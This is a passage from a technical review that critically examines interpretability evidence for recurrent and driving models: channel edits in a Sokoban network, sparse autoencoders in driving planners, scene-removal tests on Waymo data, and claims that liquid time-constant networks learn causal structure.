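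The average success rate is safer to compare with other experiments than the rate in the best-case column, which allows three attempts. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network tended not to follow edits that would have pushed a box into a dead end. For the best case, they therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end. But three attempts would succeed more often than one even if dead ends had no effect. At the average rates, three independent attempts would work at least once in 87% of cases for boxes and 20% for the player, close to the reported best-case figures.

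These experiments also ran into each of the difficulties with recurrent memory. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. In one nearly empty level, it followed the edited directions for four steps, then switched to a simpler route as soon as the edits ended. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the memory for other squares still contained contradictory information, because the researchers had edited only one square at a time. Weak edits often had no effect, and very strong ones made the network play at random.

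### Single channels instead of probes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that individual channels stored much of the plan. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and could label 75, of which 59 seemed to store the planned paths of boxes or of the player. For example, a high value in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

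The researchers then wrote to these channels at 10,000 moments of play. They counted an edit as successful if it made the player take any of the intended alternative actions.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Player probe | 20.7% |
| Channels that hold the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |

The advantage over the probe is large for the player's own movement but small for boxes, where the margins of error (about two points either way) overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. They attribute the lower score for player channels to moments when the player was pushing a box, since those channels have no effect then. The near-perfect scores in the last row are less impressive than they look because these channels supply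 the next action to the output layer, so writing to them is almost the same as choosing the move.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on this network in 2024 and found no improvement over its individual channels. Every feature they could interpret already existed in a single channel, and the autoencoder features for the next action had F1 scores 5.9 points lower on average. Distributed codes are common, but researchers should first check whether single channels carry the information.

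The 2025 study also used a gentler ablation. The researchers set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current board. This erases what the channel had carried forward but leaves it with a plausible value. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which gave a drop of 41.3%. Together with the edits, this is strong evidence that the channels have the causal role their labels describe. The main findings also held in four other trained networks.

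The Sokoban channels differ from a "pedestrian is about to cross" cell because they represent the network's own future moves, so a successful edit makes the label come true and the box does go right. Writing "about to cross" into a driving model can change its forecast or its speed, but not the pedestrian's intention. Even an edit that works every time would therefore not show whether the cell tracks a cause in the scene.

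### Sparse autoencoders in driving models

In *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026), Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard applied sparse autoencoders to two driving models, iPad and GTRS. Neither model, as they describe it, has a recurrent memory. GTRS receives camera images from two moments, joined side by side, and two of the features respond to the car ahead at different moments. But the model computes both features from the images rather than carrying them forward from an earlier step.

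GTRS gives each candidate path separate scores for progress, collisions, traffic lights and so on. Motzkus and Bernhard placed the autoencoder just before this scoring stage. The version they chose had 256 features, 64 of them active at a time, and reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the model's activity. Inserting it still lowered the overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.497. The part that an autoencoder fails to reproduce can matter to the driving, so researchers who edit its features are working with a slightly different model from the original.

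They named features by looking at the scenes that activated them most, which is correlational evidence, and at heatmaps that estimate how much each image region contributed. To link features to scores, they intervened by replacing a feature with its average value and measuring how much each score changed. Features for "car ahead" affected the collision scores, as expected, but also the score for obeying traffic lights.

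Motzkus and Bernhard explain this by saying that a close car ahead often means a junction or a red light, so the model has learned to treat the car as a sign of the light. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by separating cars from traffic lights in the scene. The intervention does support the claim that the feature affects the score. If their explanation is right, the feature has a causal role in judging traffic-light compliance, even though the car ahead doesn't determine whether a path is legal.

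They also set three features to zero, one because it had a negative influence on several scores and the other two because they correlated with it. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, which is also higher than the score of the original model without an autoencoder. The edit made the planner more cautious. Its paths stayed within the drivable area more often and caused fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

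This result shows that a small edit can change a driving model's behaviour, but it doesn't test what the three features mean, because Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the features track. They also don't report the effect of removing three random features, which matters because the score was sensitive to other changes too. With no features removed, the score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across the five autoencoders of the same basic type that they tried, a wider spread than the gain from the edit.

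All these interventions set a feature to zero or to its average. To test the "car ahead" label by writing, Motzkus and Bernhard would need to copy the feature's value from a scene with a car ahead into an open-road scene, then check whether the model favours slower paths. The braking experiment described earlier comes closer because it amplified features instead of removing them. But it changed features in a planner's current activity, not a value that a recurrent memory had carried forward from an earlier frame.

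## Changing one thing in the scene

Writing to a cell shows how the model responds to the cell's value, but not what in the street produces that value. To find that out, a researcher must change one feature of the scene, keep everything else the same, run the network again, and see whether the cell changes and whether the prediction changes with it. In the earlier kerb example, the researcher would replace the studded paving with plain slabs but keep the pedestrian, then remove the pedestrian but keep the studded paving.

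### Eight scenes for one pedestrian

The label "stop and scan before crossing" combines three features: the pedestrian has stopped, has turned their head towards the traffic, and has a crossing in front of them. Each feature can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenes. A set that includes every combination is called a factorial design.

The table shows when a cell should be active under each of five possible labels. The last column gives the closest match in the single crossing that Roshdi and colleagues used to search for cells.

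| Scene | Standing still | Head turned | Stop and scan anywhere | Waiting to cross | Stop and scan before crossing | Frames in the recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, head turned, crossing | active | active | active | active | active | 81–135 |
| Stopped, head straight, crossing | active | quiet | quiet | active | quiet | 136–158 |
| Stopped, head turned, no crossing | active | active | active | quiet | quiet | none |
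| Stopped, head straight, no crossing | active | quiet | quiet | quiet | quiet | 338–377 |
| Walking, head turned, crossing | quiet | active | quiet | quiet | quiet | most of 159–337 |
| Walking, head straight, crossing | quiet | quiet | quiet | quiet | quiet | a few near 159 and 337 |
| Walking, head turned, no crossing | quiet | active | quiet | quiet | quiet | none |
| Walking, head straight, no crossing | quiet | quiet | quiet | quiet | quiet | 0–80, 378–399 |

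Each label predicts a different pattern over the eight scenes. The recorded run lacks both scenes in which the head turns with no crossing ahead, so it can't separate "stop and scan anywhere" from "stop and scan before crossing". The other six scenes come in a fixed order, so a cell that only counts frames could match one of the labels. In a simulator, the researcher can start all eight scenes at the same randomly chosen moment. A frame-counting cell would then behave the same way in all of them.

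Real cells are rarely just on or off, so the researcher would compare averages. If $\bar y$ is the cell's average activity, the effect of stopping is

$$E_{\text{stop}}=\bar y_{\text{stopped}}-\bar y_{\text{walking}}$$

with four scenes in each average. The effects of the head and the crossing have the same form. A further quantity, the interaction, measures whether stopping matters more when the head is turned:

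$$I=(\bar y_{\text{stopped, turned}}-\bar y_{\text{walking, turned}})-(\bar y_{\text{stopped, straight}}-\bar y_{\text{walking, straight}})$$

Suppose one cell is at 1 when the pedestrian has stopped with their head turned, and at 0 otherwise. A second cell adds 0.5 for stopping and 0.5 for a turned head. In both cells, stopping and a turned head each have an average effect of 0.5. The interaction is 1 for the first cell and 0 for the second, because only the first responds specifically to the combination.

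Even in a simulator, a researcher can't hold everything else fixed. If a pedestrian stops in one scene and keeps walking at 1.4 metres per second in the other, their positions differ by nearly 3 metres after two seconds. The researcher could compare the cell's activity in the two scenes when the walking pedestrian passes the spot where the other one stands.

The same design can test memory. If a van hides the pedestrian and the later frames are identical in all eight scenes, any remaining difference in the cell must come from the hidden state carried over from earlier frames. Without this step, the difference could be a response to the current image.

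### Edits to the image code

Roshdi and colleagues changed the input to their pedestrian network by editing the 50-number code that each image is compressed into, rather than the street scene itself. Changing one or a few of the numbers had little visible effect, so they split the code into five blocks of ten. They raised every number in one block by 1, 2 or 3, then restored that block before changing the next. Doing this for 30 frames gave 15 edited versions of each frame. They had tried several ways of dividing the numbers and kept the one that was easiest to interpret.

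In their example, raising the first block added a car to the decoded image and raising the fourth added a pedestrian. They then gave the edited codes to the LSTM. When the first block was raised by 2 or 3, the LSTM predicted a cyclist in place of the car in the input. They warn that such an error could be dangerous in a driver-assistance system.

The LSTM may not have caused the error. These edits used the weaker of two autoencoders, which had lost the car and the crossing when it reconstructed a test image, so the cyclist may come from a poor image code. Placing a car at the same spot in the simulator and encoding the resulting image would be a fairer test. The experiment also doesn't test the labels of cells 134 and 100.

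An edited code may not correspond to any possible scene, because the decoder turns any 50 numbers into an image. Training a variational autoencoder pulls the codes towards a distribution in which each number has mean 0 and variance 1. If the codes followed this distribution exactly, a typical code would lie about $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.1$ from the origin. Raising ten numbers by 3 moves the code by $\sqrt{10\times 3^2}\approx 9.5$, probably into a region that contains the codes of few or no training images.

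A plausible image can still be part of an impossible sequence. A car added to a single frame appears suddenly instead of driving into view over several frames as a real car would, and the LSTM's memory still reflects an empty road. Each block also controls several features of the image, so raising it may change more than the car.

### Relevance maps and human gaze

Roshdi and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate which parts of the image mattered to the LSTM. This method works backwards from the network's output, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that contributed to it. They gave each of the 50 predicted numbers a relevance of 1 and traced that relevance back to the 50 input numbers. To turn the resulting scores into an image, they changed each input number and assigned its score to the pixels that changed most in response.

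In the cyclist example, the map highlighted the car's region even when they raised the block by only 1 and no car was visible yet. They also compared the maps for the whole crossing with those from a model that predicts where human drivers look. The average normalised scanpath saliency was 0.53 and the Pearson correlation was 0.46.

Normalised scanpath saliency measures how high the relevance map is at the points where people look. For a relevance map $R$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $N$ gaze points $p_i$, it is

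$$\text{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R(p_i)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If a map has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and people look at two points with relevance 0.3 and 0.2, the score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Random points would score 0 on average. So a score of 0.53 means relevance was about half a standard deviation above average where the model predicted drivers would look.

The Pearson correlation compares the two maps pixel by pixel, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation. Squaring 0.46 gives 0.21, so a linear fit to one map would account for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

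The moderate agreement in these scores doesn't show that the network uses what drivers look at. Drivers mostly look at the road ahead, near the middle of the image, so a map with a bright patch in the centre might score well whatever the network does. Roshdi and colleagues don't report a baseline score for such a map. They acknowledge that the gaze model represents drivers, whereas their images show a pedestrian's view. Low agreement wouldn't prove a fault either, because the LSTM has to predict the whole next image, including buildings that a driver can safely ignore.

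To show that a model's output depends on a highlighted region, a researcher has to change that region and measure the output. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, did this with an LSTM that predicts steering. At each step, the network assigns weights to 200 regions of the image, based partly on its previous hidden state. They grouped the heavily weighted regions into patches, blacked out one patch at a time, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. In two sets of driving video, 62% and 58% of the patches had no significant effect.

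So even the network's attention weights were a poor guide to what affected its steering. The percentages are less certain because blacking out a patch, like removing a cell, can disturb the network and can miss duplicated information. "Causal" in the paper's title refers to a role inside the network, not a cause in the traffic.

### Removing road users from recorded traffic

Many prediction models receive a list of road users with their positions and speeds instead of camera images, so researchers can easily remove one road user without leaving a hole in a picture. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) removed road users this way to test models that predict a self-driving car's path in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

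Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. They were told to mark a road user if in doubt. Roelofs and colleagues counted a road user as causal if any of the five had marked it, to avoid removing one that mattered. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal by this standard, but 24% of the causal road users had been marked by only one person.

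The researchers then removed different groups and measured how the prediction error changed. Each model predicted six paths, and the error was the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. The table gives the results for MultiPath++, a model built around LSTMs.

| Road users removed | Average change in error, up or down | Change relative to original error | Scenes in which the error fell |
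|---|---|---|---|
| All causal | 0.153 m | 40.6% | 42.7% |
| All non-causal | 0.141 m | 37.4% | 43.0% |
| As many non-causal as there are causal | 0.062 m | 16.4% | 49.6% |
| All stationary | 0.094 m | 25.0% | 51.0% |

Removing the non-causal road users should have made no difference, but it changed the error by 25% to 38% across the six models tested. Most of this change does not show up in the average error. For MultiPath++, the average rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because smaller errors in some scenes offset larger errors in others.

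The equal-number test is the fairest comparison between causal and non-causal road users. MultiPath++ was about two and a half times as sensitive to removing causal road users as to removing the same number of non-causal ones, so it distinguished between them to some extent. Removing all the non-causal ones can leave a busy street almost empty, which changes much more than one thing. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such scenes may be rare in the training data, and that the models may use parked cars to work out where the road goes. In one scene, removing the non-causal road users made MultiPath++ predict right turns in the middle of a straight road.

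The causal-removal figures are harder to interpret. If a slow car ahead is removed from the scene, a good model should predict that the self-driving car speeds up, which would increase the model's error against the recorded path. A large change is therefore desirable, but the test can't show whether the new prediction is right, because nobody recorded the drive without the slow car.

Traces of the deleted road user may also remain. If a bus braked for a pedestrian and the researcher deletes only the pedestrian, the bus still brakes, and the model could infer from the braking that someone is crossing.

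### Simulated pairs with known effects

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues identified two further problems with the Waymo labels in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023). The labellers were not expected to follow chains of influence, such as a car at the front of a queue that makes the others brake one by one. Also, several road users may matter together even if none makes a difference alone. If two pedestrians block the same lane, removing either one leaves it blocked.

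They therefore simulated crowds of pedestrians and ran each scene twice, with and without one pedestrian. The true effect of pedestrian $i$ on the person whose path the model predicts is the average distance between that person's two paths:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\|y-y_{i\text{ removed}}\|$$

Here the researcher knows the correct answer after removing a pedestrian. Rahimi and colleagues compared the true effect of the removal with the effect each of six models predicted. The average error was 0.02 to 0.05 for pedestrians with almost no influence, 0.33 to 0.72 for those with a direct influence, and 0.35 to 0.72 for those whose influence came only through others.

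They conclude that the models already handle irrelevant people fairly well but underestimate the effects of relevant ones. The first claim is weaker than it looks, because a model that predicted no effect for anyone would also make tiny errors on people with no influence. The second claim has better support, since most of the effects predicted by AutoBots, one of the six models, were smaller than the true ones.

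Rahimi and colleagues also trained AutoBots so that removing a more influential pedestrian from a scene changed its internal representation more. They measured this change as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the representations with and without the pedestrian. When they combined this training with only 25% of a real pedestrian dataset, the average prediction error was 0.516 metres, compared with 0.517 metres for the ordinary model trained on all the data. However, the "true" effects come only from the simulator's rules, in which pedestrians react to people nearby within a 210-degree field of view.

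### Later models that claim to use causes

Several later systems try to learn, without human labels, which road users matter. In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) added a network that estimates who influences whom and blocks information from everyone else. They report that predictions became up to 54% more robust to the removal of irrelevant road users, with little loss of accuracy.

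The definition of a cause here is Granger causality, under which X causes Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. Testing for it requires no intervention. If two pedestrians wait at the same light and one always reacts half a second sooner, the first pedestrian's step helps to predict the second's, although both are responding to the light. A model that learns this link can use it to predict the second pedestrian's step, but holding the first pedestrian back would not stop the second from crossing.

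"Counterfactual" can also mean something weaker than it suggests. *Beyond Patterns* (2025) replaces a road user's past path with zeros and runs part of the network again. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a related method that substitutes a zero, average or random path, treats the resulting prediction as bias from the surroundings, and subtracts it. Both methods are closer to ablation than to changing something in the street. Whether the zeros describe a possible road user depends on what the numbers in the path represent. Zeros might mean steady motion in a straight line, or a car that never moved from one point.

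Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (*Super Agents and Confounders*, 2026) repeated the removal test on two newer models, MTR and EDA, using the labels of Roelofs and colleagues. Removing causal road users changed the error by 61.7% and 72.7%, while removing non-causal ones changed it by 12.7% and 17.0%. The difference is much clearer than in the 2022 results, especially since most road users are non-causal, so removing the non-causal ones usually takes many more road users out of the scene.

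Other results in the same paper are less encouraging. Jost and colleagues used Shapley values, which measure how much adding each road user improves a prediction, averaged over different orders of adding them. They trained QEANet, another prediction model, five times from different random seeds. The five versions disagreed almost as much about which road users helped as they would have by chance. For MTR, the causal road users were only slightly more likely than chance to help.

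These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the removal test measures how much the prediction error changes, while the Shapley analysis measures whether a road user improves the prediction. A model can react strongly to a pedestrian and still react wrongly. An irrelevant car can also improve a prediction if its movement happens to correlate with the right answer.

Jost and colleagues then limited how much information about other road users could pass through the models. In MTR, sensitivity to removing non-causal road users fell from 12.7% to 11.6%, but sensitivity to removing causal ones also fell, from 61.7% to 58.1%. In EDA, the first figure fell from 17.0% to 14.8% and the second from 72.7% to 65.6%. They acknowledge that this made the models more robust without training them to distinguish causal road users from the rest.

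### What to hold fixed

One change in a scene leads to others over time, so a researcher has to decide which to allow. *CounterScene* (2026) changes one road user in a simulated scene and lets the others react. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) instead examines what would have happened if the self-driving car had acted differently while everyone else moved as they did in the recording.

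Suppose a pedestrian in the recording waited while the car went past, and the researcher wants to know what would have happened if the car had slowed down. Predicting again from the earlier frames is not enough, because the new prediction might contain a pedestrian who turns back or runs across. To keep the same pedestrian, the method infers the state of the scene from the whole recording, including what happened later. It then changes the car's action and works out the new result.

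A change in a memory cell is easier to trace to the edited feature if the other road users keep to their recorded movements. Letting them react makes the scene more realistic, but the cell may then be responding to their new movements.

Neither choice shows what would really have happened. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test for driving models that also answer questions in words, provides reference paths for altered scenes so that researchers can check whether a model's plan matches its answer. These paths are synthetic. They are checked for collisions and for whether the car stays on the drivable area, but a path can pass both checks and still differ from what a human driver would have done.

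### Connecting the scene to the cell

The removal tests measure predictions, and Rahimi and colleagues measure the whole internal representation. None of these results shows what a single memory cell does when a road user disappears, or whether the change in the prediction depends on that cell.

One measurement could connect them. Let $x$ be the original scene, $x'$ the scene with one change, $v$ the planned speed and $c$ the cell. The researcher runs the model on $x'$ twice, once normally and once with the cell held in every frame at the value it had in $x$. The part of the response that depends on the cell is

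$$M=v(x')-v(x';\,c\leftarrow c(x))$$

Here are invented results for the kerb cell. The reference is a simulated driver whose rules the researcher knows. Speeds are in metres per second.

| Change to the scene | Reference speed | Cell | Planned speed | Planned speed with the cell held | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian, keep the paving | +5 | −0.8 | +4 | +1 | 3 |
| Remove the paving, keep the pedestrian | 0 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.1 |

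The reference column shows that the pedestrian, not the paving, makes the simulated driver slow down. The cell tracks the pedestrian, and most of the model's response disappears when the cell can't change. If the cell tracked the paving, the large values of $M$ would be in the second row, where the reference speed doesn't change.

The researcher should start with fixed video so that the two runs stay aligned frame by frame. Holding one cell fixed while the others change can, like a swap, create an unfamiliar state, so the same checks apply. MultiPath++ would suit a version of this test, with predicted paths in place of planned speed, because it has LSTM cells and the Waymo scenes already have labels. Those scenes could supply every column except the reference, which needs simulated pairs like those of Rahimi and colleagues.

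## Small and liquid networks: whether the design makes cells causal

The tests described so far are used to work out what the cells of a finished network do. Another approach is to design a network whose cells are easy to understand from the start. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), makes the strongest claim for this approach in driving. It describes a controller with only 19 units that steered a real car around a test track. Hasani argues that people can read each unit's role from a plot of its activity, that the network learned the causal structure of lane keeping, and that its equations have the form of a causal model. The driving work also led to a journal paper by Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020).

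### A unit with a variable speed

The controller is built from the units of a liquid time-constant network (LTC). Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, define it by the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\left[\frac{1}{\tau}+f(x,I)\right]x+f(x,I)\,E$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $I$ is the input, $\tau$ is a fixed time constant, $f$ is a small neural network with learned weights, and $E$ is a learned target value. (The paper writes $A$ for the target, but $A$ has another meaning in a later equation.)

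The equation is easier to read as $dx/dt=-x/\tau+f\,(E-x)$. The first term pulls the unit back towards zero, and the second pulls it towards $E$ with strength $f$. The input therefore changes both where the unit is heading and how fast it gets there. Its effective time constant is

$$\tau_{\text{sys}}=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau f}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 1 second and $E$ is 1. When $f$ is 0, the unit decays towards 0 with a time constant of 1 second. When $f$ is 4, it approaches 0.8 with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. In an older continuous-time network, $dx/dt=-x/\tau+f$, the input changes the value the unit approaches, but the time constant stays at $\tau$.

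A computer advances the equation in small steps of length $\Delta t$:

$$x(t+\Delta t)=\frac{x(t)+\Delta t\,f\,E}{1+\Delta t\,(1/\tau+f)}$$

Each update divides a unit's old value by a number that depends on the input, which has much the same effect as an LSTM's forget gate. Hasani's driving network takes six steps per video frame at 30 frames per second. With $\tau$ at 1 second, a unit keeps about 97% of its old value from one frame to the next when $f$ is 0, and about 85% when $f$ is 4.

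A few of these units can produce complicated behaviour. In the thesis, Hasani trained networks of the older type to imitate the output of one LTC unit. The mean squared error fell from 0.0102 with one older unit to 0.0003 with ten. This helps explain how a controller can be so small, but it also means each unit is more complicated. The driving controller has about four learned parameters per connection, while the LSTM Hasani compared it with has about one.

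### Nineteen neurons

Hasani's controller is a neural circuit policy (NCP), a sparse network of LTC units whose layout loosely follows the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. He calls the units neurons and arranges them in four layers:

- 32 sensory neurons hold the features that a convolutional network extracts from each camera image.
- 12 interneurons receive signals from the sensory neurons.
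- 6 command neurons receive signals from the interneurons and from one another.
- 1 motor neuron outputs the steering command.

The count of 19 leaves out the sensory neurons, which only pass on the image features. The network has 253 connections, or synapses, and the state of neuron $i$ follows

$$C_i\frac{dx_i}{dt}=g_i\,(x_{\text{leak},i}-x_i)+\sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma\big(\gamma_{ij}(x_j-\mu_{ij})\big)\,(E_{ij}-x_i)$$

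This is the LTC equation with a separate target for each connection. The first term pulls the neuron towards its resting value $x_{\text{leak},i}$ with strength $g_i$. Each incoming connection pulls the neuron towards a target $E_{ij}$, and the pull grows with the activity of the sending neuron $j$. The weight $w_{ij}$ sets the maximum strength of this pull, $\mu_{ij}$ the threshold and $\gamma_{ij}$ the steepness of the response. A larger $C_i$ makes the neuron respond more slowly.

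A random procedure fixes the wiring before training. Each neuron connects to a set number of randomly chosen neurons in the next layer, and each connection is equally likely to excite or inhibit. Extra connections go to any neuron that would otherwise receive none. The design doesn't reserve a neuron for left turns or any other feature, so any such role has to come from training.

Only the control part of the system is this small. The convolutional layers have 79,420 learned parameters and the controller has 1,065, so nearly 99% of the parameters come before the first interneuron. If one of the 32 features fails to distinguish a lane marking from a shadow, the error carries over into the controller, however easy its neurons are to interpret.

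Hasani also tested other wirings on recorded drives. The average squared error was 3.22 for the NCP, 5.19 for a randomly wired version and 5.18 for a fully connected one. A 64-unit LSTM scored 3.17. The spread across the ten test sets was about 4 or more for nearly all of these networks, so the averages are uncertain. The two alternative wirings also fitted their training data much worse than the NCP, which suggests that the layered wiring makes these neurons easier to train. But prediction error alone can't show whether the layered wiring makes the neurons more meaningful.

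### Readings from one test track

To interpret single neurons, Hasani coloured a map of the track by each neuron's state and by its changing time constant. He describes five neurons:

| Neuron | Hasani's reading |
|---|---|
| Interneuron 1 | Active in left turns, where it also reacts faster |
| Interneuron 2 | Quickly becomes more active in right turns |
| Command neuron 1 | Active on straight road, off in left turns |
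| Command neuron 2 | Handles small corrections on straight road |
| Motor neuron | Follows the main manoeuvres and responds more smoothly in turns |

He adds that every neuron in the network can be interpreted in the same way. All five readings come from plots, so they are correlations. The driving tests intervened by adding noise to the camera images, not by changing the value of a neuron.

Some of these matches are unsurprising. The motor neuron produces the steering command, so it has to follow the car's manoeuvres. Hasani also found that a single pattern of activity accounted for 92% of the variation across the NCP's neurons, compared with 51% for the LSTM. He takes this as a sign that the NCP learned a concise representation of driving. But if most of the neurons follow one shared signal, nearly any of them will match the turns, and the "left turn" and "right turn" neurons may carry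 the same signal with opposite signs. Alternatively, a few neurons with large swings may account for most of the variation.

A neuron whose activity closely matches left turns could still be tracking the time into the lap or the scenery. The car drove around the same loop anticlockwise at a constant 4.47 metres per second, so each bend came at about the same time on every lap, with the same trees beside it. Driving the loop clockwise would help separate these explanations, because left bends would become right bends and right bends would become left. A neuron that tracks left turns should then respond at the bends where it used to be quiet.

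A neuron might also track the steering instead of the road. A researcher could separate the two by starting the car to the right of the lane centre, so that it has to steer left on a straight road.

In lane keeping, the shape of the road is a real cause of a good driver's steering, so a neuron that tracked it would be tracking a cause in the scene. But the results don't extend to a cell for "pedestrian about to cross". The researchers removed crossings and congestion from the recorded drives. In his thesis, Hasani also treats a short memory as an advantage, because drivers don't need images from more than a few seconds ago to follow a lane and an LSTM may learn accidental long-range patterns. He trained the recurrent networks on sequences of only 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds, and a van can hide a pedestrian for much longer than that.

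Hasani bases his claim about causal structure on a different kind of evidence, heatmaps of the camera image. He concludes that only the NCP learned to focus on the road's horizon, which he considers the right causal structure for the task. The method, VisualBackProp, averages the activity in each convolutional layer, then enlarges the averages and multiplies them together to produce one map. It uses nothing from the controller, so replacing the 19 trained neurons with random ones would leave the map for the same image unchanged. The heatmaps therefore can't reveal the causal role of any neuron. They also don't establish that a bright region affects the steering. Kim and Canny could test that only by blacking regions out.

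### The argument from dynamic causal models

Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, offer a more general argument based on the equations. They compare LTCs with dynamic causal models, which Friston, Harrison and Penny introduced in 2003 to study how brain regions influence one another. A simple model of this kind has the bilinear form

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(A+I\,B)\,x+C\,I$$

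Here $x$ is the activity of the regions and $I$ is an input, such as a picture on a screen.

- $A$ describes how the regions influence one another when there is no input.
- $B$ describes how the input changes those influences. Vorbach and colleagues say that it controls "internal interventions".
- $C$ describes how strongly the input drives the regions directly. They say that it controls "external interventions".

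For example, a moving picture may directly excite one visual area, which is an effect in $C$. It may also strengthen that area's influence on another, which is an effect in $B$.

The claimed link between the two kinds of model became stronger over time. Hasani and colleagues wrote that the LTC equation "might resemble" a dynamic causal model, whereas Vorbach and colleagues state that LTCs are dynamic causal models. Their proof has two steps. They first use an earlier result that the LTC equation has a unique solution, so the starting state and the inputs determine everything that follows. They then calculate $B$ and $C$ for an LTC with $f=\tanh(W_r x+WI+b)$, where $W_r$ holds the recurrent weights and $W$ the input weights:

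$$C=W(1-f^2)\odot E$$

$$B=W(f^2-1)\odot\big[2W_r f\odot(E-x)+1\big]$$

Since the weights determine both quantities, Vorbach and colleagues conclude that the network can account for internal and external interventions. The only condition is that $f$ is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They also argue that training such a network by gradient descent yields a causal model.

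### The same form at any weights

The proof puts no condition on what the network has learned. Take a single LTC unit with no recurrent weights, $\tau=1$, $E=1$ and $b=0$. It has two inputs: $p$ is 1 when a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and $q$ is 1 when the camera shows studded paving. For small weights $u$ and $v$ on these inputs, $f$ is approximately $up+vq$, and the unit follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}\approx(-1-up-vq)\,x+up+vq$$

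This is the bilinear form, with $A=-1$. Here are three versions of the unit:

| Unit | Weight on pedestrian, $u$ | Weight on paving, $v$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the pedestrian | 0.5 | 0 | $(-1-0.5p)x+0.5p$ |
| Responds to the paving | 0 | 0.5 | $(-1-0.5q)x+0.5q$ |
| Untrained, random weights | −0.3 | 0.2 | $(-1+0.3p-0.2q)x-0.3p+0.2q$ |

All three units satisfy the conditions of the proof, including the one that wrongly links paving to slowing down and the one that has learned nothing. The form guarantees that an input can affect a unit both directly and by changing how fast the unit responds. It doesn't determine which input the unit uses, or whether that input corresponds to a cause in the street.

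The word "intervention" is part of the difficulty, because Pearl's definition requires the input to be set from outside. In a brain-imaging experiment, the researcher does this by deciding when the picture appears. A driving model's input comes from a camera, and nobody has controlled whether a pedestrian appears independently of the paving. If the two always appear together in the training data, nothing in the data leads gradient descent to favor a unit that tracks the pedestrian over one that tracks the paving.

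The bilinear form is also not distinctive enough to support the argument. Friston and colleagues obtained it as an approximation to a general system with inputs, so other smooth recurrent networks have their own $A$, $B$ and $C$. For the older continuous-time network with the same $f$, differentiating gives $C=W(1-f^2)$ and, for a single unit, $B=-2W_rWf(1-f^2)$. An LTC still differs from that network because its input changes a unit's speed even when the recurrent weights are zero.

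Vorbach and colleagues exclude neural ordinary differential equations, a broader class of continuous-time networks, arguing that they can't account for interventions. But the equation they give for this class has no input term. Hasani and colleagues write the same class with an input, so $B$ and $C$ exist for it too. For LSTMs, Vorbach and colleagues accept that the gates could count as an implicit intervention but see no direct theoretical link to dynamic causal models.

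### Causal form as a helpful bias

A defender of LTCs could accept all this and argue more modestly that a unit whose speed depends on its input might make the right solutions easier to learn, since every network design makes some solutions easier to learn than others. When a pedestrian steps out, for instance, the unit could quickly replace its old state. Vorbach and colleagues describe the causal form as a source of helpful biases. Experiments would then have to test whether it helps.

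Their own experiments used simulated drones that learned from demonstrations. The table shows the share of 50 clear-weather flights that succeeded. CT-GRU and ODE-RNN are continuous-time recurrent networks, and the convolutional network has no memory.

| Controller | Reach a fixed target | Follow a moving target | Follow a trail of markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 36% | 50% | 0% |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% | 2% |
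| ODE-RNN | 18% | 52% | 4% |
| CT-GRU | 40% | 38% | 0% |
| NCP | 48% | 78% | 30% |

The NCP came first on every task, but with 50 flights each, a gap of less than about 20 points could easily arise by chance, so its lead over the runner-up is convincing only for the trail of markers. That task also shows how open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. In the forest, the ODE-RNN matched the recorded demonstrations better than the NCP did, but it almost never finished the trail when it flew the drone.

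Vorbach and colleagues attribute the NCP's success to its causal structure, citing VisualBackProp heatmaps in which the NCP's attention stays on the target, a red cube. The cube is a real cause of the correct route, since the demonstrator planned its path to reach it. But these maps have the same weakness as those from the test track. A direct test would be to move the cube, leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and see whether the drone turns.

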